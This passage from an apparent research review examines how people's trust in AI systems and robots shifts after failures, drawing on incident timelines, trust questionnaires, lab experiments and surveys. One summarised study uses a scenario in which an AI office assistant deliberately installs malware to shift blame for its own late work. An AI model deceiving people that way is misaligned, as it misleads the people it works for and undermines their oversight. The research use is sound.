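| Claude Code's quality | 4 March 2026 | Complaints from early March, all three causes by 20 April | Full explanation on 23 April |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | Early on 3 October | Complete video to the DMV on 13 October |
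| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | January 2026 | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | From 27 July |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | 7 October |

Cruise detected its failure within hours but was slow to disclose it. Anthropic took months to detect the incidents in its cybersecurity tests but began contacting the affected organisations three days after finding them. With Claude Code, most of the delay was in working out the cause, since users had been describing the symptoms all along. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic in both cases, but Cruise already had the video. It needed one person responsible for making sure every regulator knew what the video showed, and Quinn Emanuel found that nobody had taken on that responsibility.

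Accountability also improved safety fairly directly in two instances. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered three of Anthropic's incidents, and preparing for METR's investigation uncovered the fourth. In the Claude Code case, users' reports helped Anthropic find the faults. Disclosure was less effective at settling arguments about motive. Anthropic could publish the faulty instruction and the date it was removed, but it couldn't prove to suspicious customers why it had added the instruction.

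None of this shows how often technical failures turn into failures of accountability. Suppose AI companies have 1,000 serious technical failures and handle 50 of them dishonestly or carelessly. Journalists report on 40 of those 50 and on only 20 of the other 950. Someone studying the 60 published cases would find that companies had mishandled two-thirds of them, although they had mishandled only 5% of all the failures.

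The bias can also work the other way, because successful cover-ups never become cases to study. Three of the four failures in the table are Anthropic's, partly because it published long accounts of its own mistakes. A company that published nothing would be much harder to include. Even the unusually precise figures from Anthropic's July review (six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500) come from tests in which models were instructed to attack something. To estimate how often companies mishandle their failures, researchers would need a list of failures that someone compiled before knowing how each company responded.

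## How failure on one quality affects judgements of the others

When Claude Code got worse in 2026, users got bad code while Anthropic was implying that nothing was wrong, so the case can't show how much bad code alone would have lowered their opinion of the company's honesty. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single failure. Researchers describe a robot or let people work with one, make it fail in one respect, and ask people to rate its other qualities too.

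### What the questionnaires measure

Most of these experiments don't ask about safety, reliability and accountability directly. They use older lists of what makes someone or something seem trustworthy. The most influential comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who wrote the common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, proposed that people judge one another on three qualities:

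- Ability is skill in a particular area.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. Consistency counts towards it, and so does a match between words and actions.

Mayer and colleagues describe ability, benevolence and integrity as separable but related. A mentor can wish an employee well, for example, and still damage her career by not knowing how the company works.

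Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted this list to machines. Performance is what a system does and how well, purpose is why its designers built it, and process is how it works. These correspond roughly to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See also described trust as more or less "specific", as Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. If a refund agent wrongly refused a customer whose trust was very specific, the customer would doubt only how it handles refunds.

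A questionnaire designed for robots, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, comes from Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*. People rate a robot from 0 to 7 on 16 items, or answer "does not fit". The items form four subscales:

- Reliable: reliable, predictable, consistent, someone you can count on.
- Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous.
- Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity.
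- Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic.

Ullman and Malle call the first two "capacity trust" and the other two "moral trust".

None of these lists matches the three pillars exactly:

| Pillar | Closest qualities | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability, performance, "reliable" and "capable" | Mayer and colleagues count consistency under integrity, and no list covers whether a service is available |
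| Safety | Parts of ability, benevolence and purpose | No list covers how likely or how severe harm is |
| Accountability | Integrity, process, "ethical" and "sincere" | These describe the system's character or workings, while accountability also needs records and someone who will put mistakes right |

Safety matches the rating scales least well. If a shop's AI refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the customer might lower her rating of the agent's ability because it blundered, or of its benevolence because she thinks the shop doesn't care about her. Two equally alarmed customers could therefore lower their ratings on different scales.

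Accountability is almost as hard to place, since an agent that seems sincere may belong to an organization that deletes its logs. Baltes and colleagues also cite research that links auditing and regulation to perceived benevolence, which would put accountability under a different quality. A later version of Ullman and Malle's measure has a "transparent" subscale, which is closer to accountability but still doesn't cover who bears the consequences of a mistake.

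### Changing one quality in a story

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested whether news about one quality changes only the ratings of that quality. They recruited 798 people online and analysed answers from 759 of them. Participants each read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, and rated it on all 16 items. They then read that the robot had changed in one respect, for better or worse, and rated it again.

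The airport robot chose suspicious travellers for body searches. It could change in these ways:

| Quality | At first | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes its task 7 times out of 10 | 10 times out of 10 | 4 times out of 10 |
| Capable | Selects travellers | Does so by itself | Does so only when a supervisor prompts it |
| Ethical | Follows most of the airport's procedures | Follows all of them | Disregards them |
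| Sincere | Selects travellers | Gives the reason | Doesn't give the real reason |

News about one quality moved ratings of the others, and each kind of news affected every subscale to some extent. A change in reliability accounted for 6% to 24% of the variation in how far ratings moved, depending on the subscale, and a change in ethics accounted for 13% to 23%.

The participants had good reason to rate the robot as less capable too, because a security robot that disregards the airport's procedures is doing its job badly as well as unethically.

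However, the four subscales formed two groups. The capacity ratings, "reliable" and "capable", rose and fell together, and so did the moral ratings, "ethical" and "sincere". A statistical analysis of all 16 items found the same two groups. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for about 40% of the variation in the capacity ratings, compared with 17% for the moral ratings. Ullman and Malle add that even these two groups followed notably similar patterns.

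In the story closest to a failure of accountability, the robot didn't give the real reason for its choice. Changes in sincerity had almost no effect, accounting for at most 3% of the variation on any subscale. That may be due more to the story than to accountability, since the first description gave participants no reason to expect an explanation. Changes in capability had an equally weak effect.

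### A game with money at stake

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues used a game with real money in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*. Each of 44 participants started with $50 and lent up to $13 a round to a partner. The partner ran through a virtual maze, collected boxes that earned money, and sent some of it back. Half the design used a human partner in another room, and half used a small humanoid robot on the participant's desk. The researchers had recorded all the runs in advance.

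The partner behaved well at first. In the third and fourth rounds, it failed in one of three ways:

- In an ability failure, it ran into buildings and wandered off to where there were no boxes.
- In an integrity failure, it collected as many boxes as before but sent back less than it had promised.
- In a benevolence failure, it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it couldn't share.

Participants got the same amount back in all three cases, so only the apparent reason for the loss differed. After each round, they rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. The table gives effect sizes (partial eta squared), which measure the share of variation a factor accounts for after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

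| Outcome | Change over the rounds | How far the change depended on the kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ability rating | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Benevolence rating | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrity rating | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Amount lent | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Ability ratings fell furthest when the partner performed badly. But integrity ratings fell after every kind of failure, and they did not differ reliably between a partner that was clumsy and one that kept the money.

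Alarcon and colleagues call their study underpowered. It had only about seven people for each combination of partner and failure, so it could easily have missed a difference. The clumsy partner had also broken a promise, because it sent back less than it had said it would. Participants couldn't see how much it had earned, so they might reasonably have suspected it of keeping some.

*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises four studies from the same project, with 953 participants online and 204 in person. The second study, which used only human partners, found that failure on one quality had a larger effect on ratings of the others. Ability failures lowered ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity more than any other type of failure did, so a partner's integrity rating fell further after an ability failure than after a broken promise.

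The project's results are mixed on whether people judge robots more harshly than humans. In the third study, held in person, robots lost more overall trustworthiness than humans after failures of ability and benevolence. In the fourth, held online, humans lost more after a failure of ability. Alarcon's summary mentions only the bias against robots. In the study of 44 people, ratings of robots and humans didn't differ reliably, and participants lent more to robots than to humans after a failure.

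The results were more consistent when a partner performed well but returned too little money without explanation. In the first, third and fourth studies, people lost about as much trust in robots as in humans. Alarcon suggests that their beliefs about machines had no effect because they couldn't tell why the partner had let them down.

In the fourth study, participants who tended to think that machines either work perfectly or don't work at all lowered their ratings of the robot's benevolence after it failed more than other participants did. The failure seems to have made them doubt the robot's goodwill as well as its skill.

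### Mistakes by robots in the same room

An overall trust score can hide changes in opposite directions. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, asked 40 young adults to build figures from blocks. Half took spoken instructions from a person and half from a robot with a humanlike face. In the second of three rounds, the instructions contained a deliberate mistake. These are the average ratings after the first round and after the mistake:

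| Rating | Robot, before | Robot, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.19 | 4.39 | 6.32 | 4.31 |
| Benevolence | 3.36 | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| Willingness to rely | 4.71 | 4.34 | 6.10 | 4.35 |
| Average of the three | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.94 | 4.63 |

Guo found that the robot's average rating fell by only 0.33 after the mistake, too little to rule out no change. This average hides how much the mistake affected participants' view of the robot's competence. Its competence rating fell by 1.80, almost as much as the human's, but its benevolence rating rose by 1.18, which partly offset the drop.

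Participants may have rated the robot as more benevolent for reasons other than its mistake. It admitted the mistake before they rated it, and one participant liked that it "wanted to shoulder the blame". Participants were also getting to know the robot. After the first round, one had complained that it didn't seem to care, and its benevolence rating rose again after the third round. Guo had no group whose robot made no mistakes, so the experiment can't separate these causes. It does show that a robot's perceived competence can fall sharply without its perceived benevolence also falling.

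In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the admission by asking for ratings before the robot apologised. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks, fetching foam blocks for a wall and counting the bricks left in storage. The robot succeeded at each task and then failed at it.

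On a scale from 0 to 100, overall trust in the robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when it failed to fetch blocks, and from 74.2 to 54.1 when it failed at counting. Ratings of whether the robot met the needs of the task fell much further, from 86 to 41 for the fetching failure and from 81 to 42 for the counting failure.

Naderi and colleagues then grouped the items by meaning. The failed delivery lowered ratings of competence and consistency most, from the 70s to the low 50s. It also lowered ratings of warmth, which covers being friendly and communicating well, from the 70s to the mid-60s. Ratings of how responsibly and independently the robot acted fell from the mid-60s to the high 50s.

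### Why ratings move together

In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression of something influence judgements of its particular qualities. A customer wrongly refused a refund might rate the refund agent as careless with her data simply because the refusal made her dislike the agent.

A halo effect could explain what Mao, Shi and colleagues found in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (July 2026). They showed 270 American Reddit users a post with an AI assistant beside it. Participants who thought the assistant was more intelligent also tended to rate its ability, integrity and benevolence higher, with standardised coefficients of 0.651, 0.493 and 0.364 respectively. Among people who found the assistant equally humanlike, those who rated its intelligence one standard deviation higher typically rated its ability 0.651 standard deviations higher.

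The assistant never failed, so these numbers don't measure how a failure would affect people's ratings. Participants also gave all their ratings in one survey, and someone who likes AI in general would tend to rate every quality highly.

In part of the study, the assistant displayed one function to some participants, chosen at random, and three to others. Participants noticed the extra functions, but none of the three trust ratings changed reliably. This does not show that the correlations were only a halo, because the extra functions raised perceived intelligence by only about 0.128, and even that increase was uncertain. If perceived intelligence does improve the other ratings by the full estimated amounts, the expected gain in benevolence would still be only about 0.128 × 0.364, or 0.05. The study measured a gain of 0.04 and was too small to distinguish either number from zero.

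The second explanation is that people are reasoning sensibly. Suppose one in five refund agents comes from a careless developer, whose agents wrongly refuse 10% of claims and leak the customer's address in 1%. Other agents wrongly refuse 2% and leak an address in 0.1%. Before a customer knows anything about her agent, the chance that it will leak her address is 0.28%. If it wrongly refuses her claim, the chance that it came from a careless developer rises from 20% to 56%, and the chance of a leak on her next claim rises to 0.6%.

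Although she has seen only a wrong refusal, she now has good reason to think the agent is about twice as likely to leak her address as she had thought. Raising her estimate to 5% would be an overreaction. The questionnaires don't show whether a change in trust is justified or excessive, because no fact about a robot establishes that 4 is the correct rating for its integrity and 3 is too low.

People may also draw conclusions about motive from a failure. A refund agent that wrongly refuses claims saves the shop money, so its mistakes look more suspicious than those of an agent that pays out too much. Many Claude Code users similarly inferred that Anthropic had lowered quality to save computing power.

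The third explanation is that the scales overlap. Mayer and colleagues count consistency as part of integrity, so an erratic agent could score lower on integrity even if nobody doubted its honesty. If one of six integrity questions asks about consistency and its answer falls from 4 to 1, the average integrity score falls by half a point even if the other five answers stay the same. Similarly, Naderi and colleagues include effective communication in their warmth group, and a robot that fails to gather information may well seem a poor communicator.

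The scales overlap to varying degrees. Mao and colleagues found that their most similar pair, ability and integrity, had an overlap of 0.68, where 1 would mean that people didn't distinguish the two at all. An expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) found that the paper introducing the original Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust reported no test of validity, or whether it measures what its designers intended.

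A halo effect alone can't explain all these results. It would pull every rating in the same direction, but the Delft robot's competence and benevolence ratings moved in opposite directions. It also doesn't explain why competence fell so much more than warmth at Virginia Tech, or why Ullman and Malle's ratings formed two groups. A weaker halo effect could still have contributed to the ratings in each study, along with overlapping questions and participants' sensible inferences from one quality to another.

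Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the failure the same and changing its cause. Suppose a refund agent loses a customer's claim. One group of customers learns that a flood damaged the data centre, and another learns that the shop had ignored warnings about its software. Sensible customers would doubt the agent's privacy protections much more in the second case. If both groups doubted them equally, a halo effect would be the more likely explanation. To reduce the overlap between scales, researchers could ask customers for a prediction, such as how many of the next 1,000 customers will have their addresses leaked, and compare it with the true rate.

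### Outages, missing records and serious losses

In all of these experiments, the robots and human partners were available but did something wrong. A customer who sees an error page hasn't seen the agent do anything, so she has less evidence about its skill or honesty than the participants had. After the fifth outage in a month, she might still conclude that the shop doesn't care about her, but the experiments didn't measure how many customers would.

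No participant learned that a system had kept no records, either. Mao and colleagues tested something similar by giving some participants a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its answers. The explanation had no reliable effect on any rating of trust, including integrity, but nothing had gone wrong, so nobody needed it. A customer appealing against a refusal might care much more about whether the shop can find out what happened.

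The losses were also small. Only Alarcon and colleagues' game involved money, and participants risked a few dollars of what the researchers had just given them. Losing £2,000 on a sofa, or having a stranger learn one's address, could change judgements more and for longer. Researchers can't ethically cause such losses, but they could interview people who have suffered them. Several things usually go wrong at once in these cases, however, which was also the difficulty with Claude Code.

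Finally, every partner that failed in these studies was a robot or a person. The one software assistant worked as its designers intended. People may judge a robot's goodwill partly from its face and voice, which a refund agent on a website usually lacks, so these effects could be much larger or smaller for the AI products that most people use.

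## How distrust spreads between components, products and companies

If a shop's refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may also lose trust in the shop's parcel-tracking assistant, a rival shop's agent, or AI in general.

Psychologists have two hypotheses about how people respond when one part of a system fails. The first is component-specific trust, where people judge each part on its own record, so a fault in one doesn't affect their trust in the others. The second is system-wide trust, where people treat the parts as one unit, so a fault in one lowers their trust in the rest. People often lose less trust in the sound parts than in the faulty one, but researchers usually still count this as system-wide trust.

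### Gauges, oxygen masks and rental cars

Early experiments suggested that people trust each component of a system separately. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed. Participants could control the subsystems by hand or leave them to the automation. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, report that participants' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

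Keller and Rice (2009), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, found that an unreliable automated aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own aid, which gave advice that participants could follow or ignore. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, point out as weaknesses that the sample was small and came from one university, and that the faulty aid made up half of the system.

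Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with a faulty aid. They also removed the flying task so that participants had nothing else to do. Trust still fell across the system.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) increased the number of gauges to eight, each with its own aid. Seven of the aids were perfect and one was 70% reliable. For some participants, the unreliable aid raised false alarms, and for others it missed real faults. Both kinds of error made participants distrust the perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect. They made participants less willing to act when another aid raised an alarm and less willing to leave a gauge alone when its aid was silent. The eight aids together were right about 96% of the time, so even someone who judged every aid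 by that average had little reason to ignore the perfect ones.

Distrust can also spread from one component to others when people only imagine a failure. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, reports a survey in which some participants imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, while others imagined an uneventful flight. Both groups then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. The first group trusted all five less, and for most of the other devices the difference was nearly as large as for the masks.

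Rice and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans and asked another 120 to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. They report that, in both surveys, distrust spread to the devices that worked. The failure had a large effect on average trust (partial eta squared of 0.37 for the plane and 0.33 for the car), but those averages include the faulty device, so the effect sizes don't measure the spread alone.

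Rice and colleagues then looked at which people were most prone to system-wide distrust. Age, income, education and familiarity with automation didn't predict it. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the working devices on the plane and 18% in the car. However, the researchers measured each person's loss against the average rating of the group that imagined no failure. Someone who had always distrusted machines would seem to have lost a lot of trust, so the predictor may partly reflect how people felt about automation before they read the story.

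### One voice or four

Some researchers have tried to stop the spread by making the parts of a system easier to tell apart. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, but distrust spread as it did among identical drones. In another experiment, participants received feedback on how well each component was doing. They no longer trusted every component equally, but a faulty one still lowered their trust in the others.

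Lopez and colleagues gave the parts different voices instead. Their 82 participants, all students, used a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms. They could move the sliders themselves or leave a room to a voice assistant. Half of them had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. Every room worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room system was only 60% reliable. These are the average trust ratings, from 0 to 100:

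| Assistants | Room | Before the fault | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 |
| One voice | Average of the other three | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | Living room (faulty) | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices | Average of the other three | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell in the faulty room, and the small drop in the other rooms wasn't statistically significant. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose by about 19 points. Lopez and colleagues call this system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with changes in trust in all four. But distrust didn't spread to the other three rooms, since trust in them rose.

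One explanation is contrast, because a perfect bedroom looks better beside an unreliable living room. Another is that participants were correcting their first ratings, which were surprisingly low for a system that had made no mistakes. Neither explains why the ratings rose only with a single voice. Perhaps it mattered that the assistant was honest when the living-room lights failed. An assistant that admits its failures in one room gives people a reason to believe it when it reports success in another, but with four voices, only the living-room assistant had a failure to admit. The experiment didn't test this idea.

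The number of voices had no reliable effect on how often participants used the automation. After the fault appeared, participants across both groups used it less in the living room and more in the other rooms.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

One component's errors do not always make experts distrust the others. In the best-known example, from the US Air Force, 13 experienced fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). On each mission, they watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable on four of the missions, but the pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly.

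The sample was too small to rule out a moderate spread of distrust. With 13 pilots, a simple comparison of missions with and without a faulty drone would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the drop were at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, said that other researchers needed to replicate it.

If the result is real, either the pilots' expertise or the realism of their task could explain it, since most earlier experiments tested students on less realistic tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test students in the same simulator or pilots on the simple gauges from the earlier experiments.

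Experience with a particular system seems to matter more than general knowledge in whether people trust its components separately. Lopez and colleagues note that only three experiments, including Lee and Moray's, lasted several days, and that these three are among the few to find component-specific trust. In most of the others, participants had less than an hour to learn what each part could do. Military cadets in another experiment still showed system-wide trust, though they may have had some familiarity with drones.

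Lopez and colleagues also suggest that people judge parts separately when they have time and can choose how to do the task. Jackson's master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), offers some support. Participants monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid, and an unreliable drone made them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. But workload is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fighter pilots were busy too, and Rice and Geels found system-wide trust when participants had only one task.

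### From one algorithm to another

All the components in these experiments belonged to one system. Distrust can also spread between AI systems run by separate organisations. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 experiments, mostly about government benefits, with 3,724 participants.

In one experiment, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the original article, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was about as large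 in two similar experiments, one with a nationally representative sample and one with people who had trained or worked in technology.

These ratings don't show how far the article changed anyone's mind, because no group rated Kentucky's system without first reading about a failure. Participants might have expected more mistakes from algorithms all along. In a later experiment, Longoni and colleagues tried to address this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average. The gap remained, at 5.44 to 4.77.

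Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they told some participants that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common:

| Information about contractors | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Different contractors, few similarities | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The information nearly removed the gap. It should have made little difference if participants had simply disliked algorithms. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people generalise from one algorithm to another because they see algorithms as more alike than humans are. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, which reports four experiments with the same basic pattern, instead attributes this generalising to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be true, since someone who thinks machines never learn has less reason to expect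 one to differ from the next.

The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Participants rated this arrangement 4.30, slightly below a person working alone. However, they may have expected the person to catch mistakes, which would lower the rating even if they distrusted the algorithm as much as before.

Longoni and colleagues also compared algorithms with companies. After a scandal over miscalculated benefits, participants rated the likelihood of another failure at 5.14 for a different algorithm, 4.46 for a different person and 4.21 for a different brand. Participants assumed that people had made most of the brand's decisions, so distrust might spread further between companies known for their AI. Earlier research on brands suggests that a scandal spreads to rivals when the company or the faulty feature is typical of its industry.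 For instance, a scandal over one burger chain's meat may lower people's opinion of another chain.

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found in *One Bad Apple* that people who saw one algorithm perform poorly became more averse even to algorithms that do a different job. They link this to lower confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

### Judging all AIs by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's bad behaviour affects people's moral opinion of AI in general. Participants read about an office assistant, either human or AI. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its own late work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally.

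| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After immoral behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The ratings of assistants come from an experiment with 720 people, in which distrust of the group grew about as much for humans as for chatbots. The ratings of all AIs and all humans come from a second experiment with 684 people, which named the assistant Ezal. In that experiment, one bad AI made people think worse of all AIs, but one bad human had almost no effect on their view of all humans.

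Manoli and colleagues describe this as judging AIs more harshly than humans. Participants' ratings of AIs did change more than their ratings of humans, but even after reading about the bad AI, they thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

The difference may also be fairer than it sounds. Suppose someone has known 1,000 people, 100 of them dishonest. Meeting one more dishonest person raises the proportion from 10% to 10.1%. If she has used only ten AI systems and one misled her, an eleventh that also misleads her raises the proportion from 10% to 18%. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people lack enough experience of AI to have settled opinions of it.

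Distrust seems to spread less easily from a human to an AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video in which a technician scanned a patient's leg for a blood clot. The technician either made no mistakes or made two and corrected them. In some versions, an AI checked the scan and pointed out the mistakes. Kim and colleagues combined the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advisers, for a total of 323 people.

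The expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert that were used in both experiments. Among the 219 participants who saw an AI, the mistakes had no significant effect on trust in the AI, or in the human and AI as a team. This is a weak test of whether a human's failure can reduce trust in an AI, because the AI was always right and had caught the expert's mistakes, which gave participants a reason to trust it more. Kim and colleagues also didn't directly test whether the mistakes affected trust in the expert more than trust in the AI.

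### When the spread is rational

How much a customer should doubt a second product depends on how likely it is to share a cause of failure with the first. Suppose she knows that one company made both the shop's refund agent and its tracking assistant. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is good, in which case each product fails on 5% of requests. If the company is bad, each fails on 40%. Before she uses either product, she should expect the tracking assistant to fail 12% of the time:

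0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

The refund agent then fails on her first request. The probability of having a good company and a failure is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the probability of having a bad company and a failure is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The company is therefore twice as likely to be bad as good, so the probability that it is bad has risen from 20% to two-thirds. The expected failure rate of the tracking assistant is now:

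⅓ × 5% + ⅔ × 40% ≈ 28%

The customer should more than double her estimate, although the tracking assistant has made no errors. If an unrelated company made the tracking assistant, and the two products share no other cause of failure, her estimate should stay at 12%. The table covers a few other cases.

| What the customer knows | Expected failure rate of the tracking assistant |
|---|---|
| She has used neither product | 12% |
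| The refund agent failed, and another company made the assistant | 12% |
| The refund agent failed, and there is an even chance that one company made both | 20% |
| The refund agent failed, and one company made both | 28% |
| As above, but the assistant has since worked 5 times | 11% |
| As above, but the assistant has since worked 10 times | 6% |

After the tracking assistant succeeds five times, its own record outweighs the refund agent's failure, and the customer should trust it slightly more than she did at the start.

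The airline passengers knew nothing about the flaps except that the same plane had faulty oxygen masks, so some loss of trust in them was reasonable. Participants in the gauge experiments had less reason to lose trust in the perfect aids, which kept giving correct advice. But they had to notice that the advice was correct, which is harder while flying a drone.

It can also be rational to generalise more from AI than from people. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw in one is usually in the other, while two clerks doing the same job may have very different habits. This reasoning applied poorly to the algorithms in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, since states and agencies often use separate contractors. Participants evidently didn't assume the contractors were separate until someone told them.

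Customers usually can't tell which products share underlying software. After one product fails, a customer who judges by brand could reject the same company's reliable assistant, even though it runs on unrelated software, and switch to a competitor whose agent uses the same faulty model.

### Comparing users with Bayes' rule

The calculation above uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability based on new evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared real users with this rule. The 240 participants did three kinds of task with what they were told was one AI. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order, and after each trial estimated the chance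 that the AI would be right next time.

Within a task, the researchers calculated how far each estimate should move:

change = (outcome − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, and *n* is the number of observations the user's first estimate is worth. Suppose a user starts with an estimate of 60%, with *n* = 4, and the AI gets its first answer wrong. The estimate should change by (0 − 0.6)/5 = −0.12, to 48%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required, so a typical participant would end at about 54%.

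The researchers calculated *n* by asking participants beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Participants reacted less than these predictions implied. They may have been slow to learn or overestimated how much a single answer would sway them.

Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. A participant whose final estimate was 10 points higher than another's typically began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could reflect general optimism about AI. But in an analysis that left out participants' own estimates, the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted their expectations in the next. Optimism can't easily explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

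Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, because a rational user would start afresh with each task. This seems too strict when the same AI does all three tasks. A model that is bad at grammar may be poorly trained in general, just as a company with one bad product may make others. In the shop example, a customer who thought there was a 30% to 40% chance of a shared maker would carry over 3 to 4 points out of every 10. Participants carried over about the right amount if the tasks were that closely connected, and too much if they were less connected.

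People may also misjudge which tasks are connected. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which people assumed that AI finds the same problems hard as humans do, and so read too much into its failures on problems that are easy for people and its successes on difficult ones. If a clerk couldn't count the three pairs of shoes in an order, a customer would be right to doubt that he could handle a complicated warranty claim, but an AI agent that made the same mistake might still handle the claim well.

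## What people do after a failure, and what repairs trust

A customer who says she no longer trusts an AI refund agent may still use it the next day. Most experiments on how distrust spreads ask people for ratings or predictions, which may not match what they do later.

### What surveys ask

Between November 2024 and January 2025, University of Melbourne researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 66% used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% of respondents therefore used AI without being willing to trust it. The consulting firm KPMG helped fund the survey, though University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) says the university's team worked independently. IT-Online reports that people had become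 less trusting since the previous study, which covered 17 countries before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

Use of large language models has kept growing in the United States. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of adults surveyed in May 2026 had used one in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on these models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. The 22% may leave out people who felt manipulated and then stopped using the models.

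Polls can differ widely on how the public views AI. *Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents viewed AI positively in August 2026, 26% negatively and 25% neutrally. A month later, Navigator Research found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By early October, those figures were 46% and 45%, according to its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

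Between August and September, the two polls differed by 25 points on negative views but by only 6 on positive ones. Much of this may be due to neutral answers, which a quarter of Harris's respondents gave, while 93% of Navigator's September respondents gave a favourable or unfavourable view. People with mild doubts may have called themselves neutral in one poll and unfavourable in the other.

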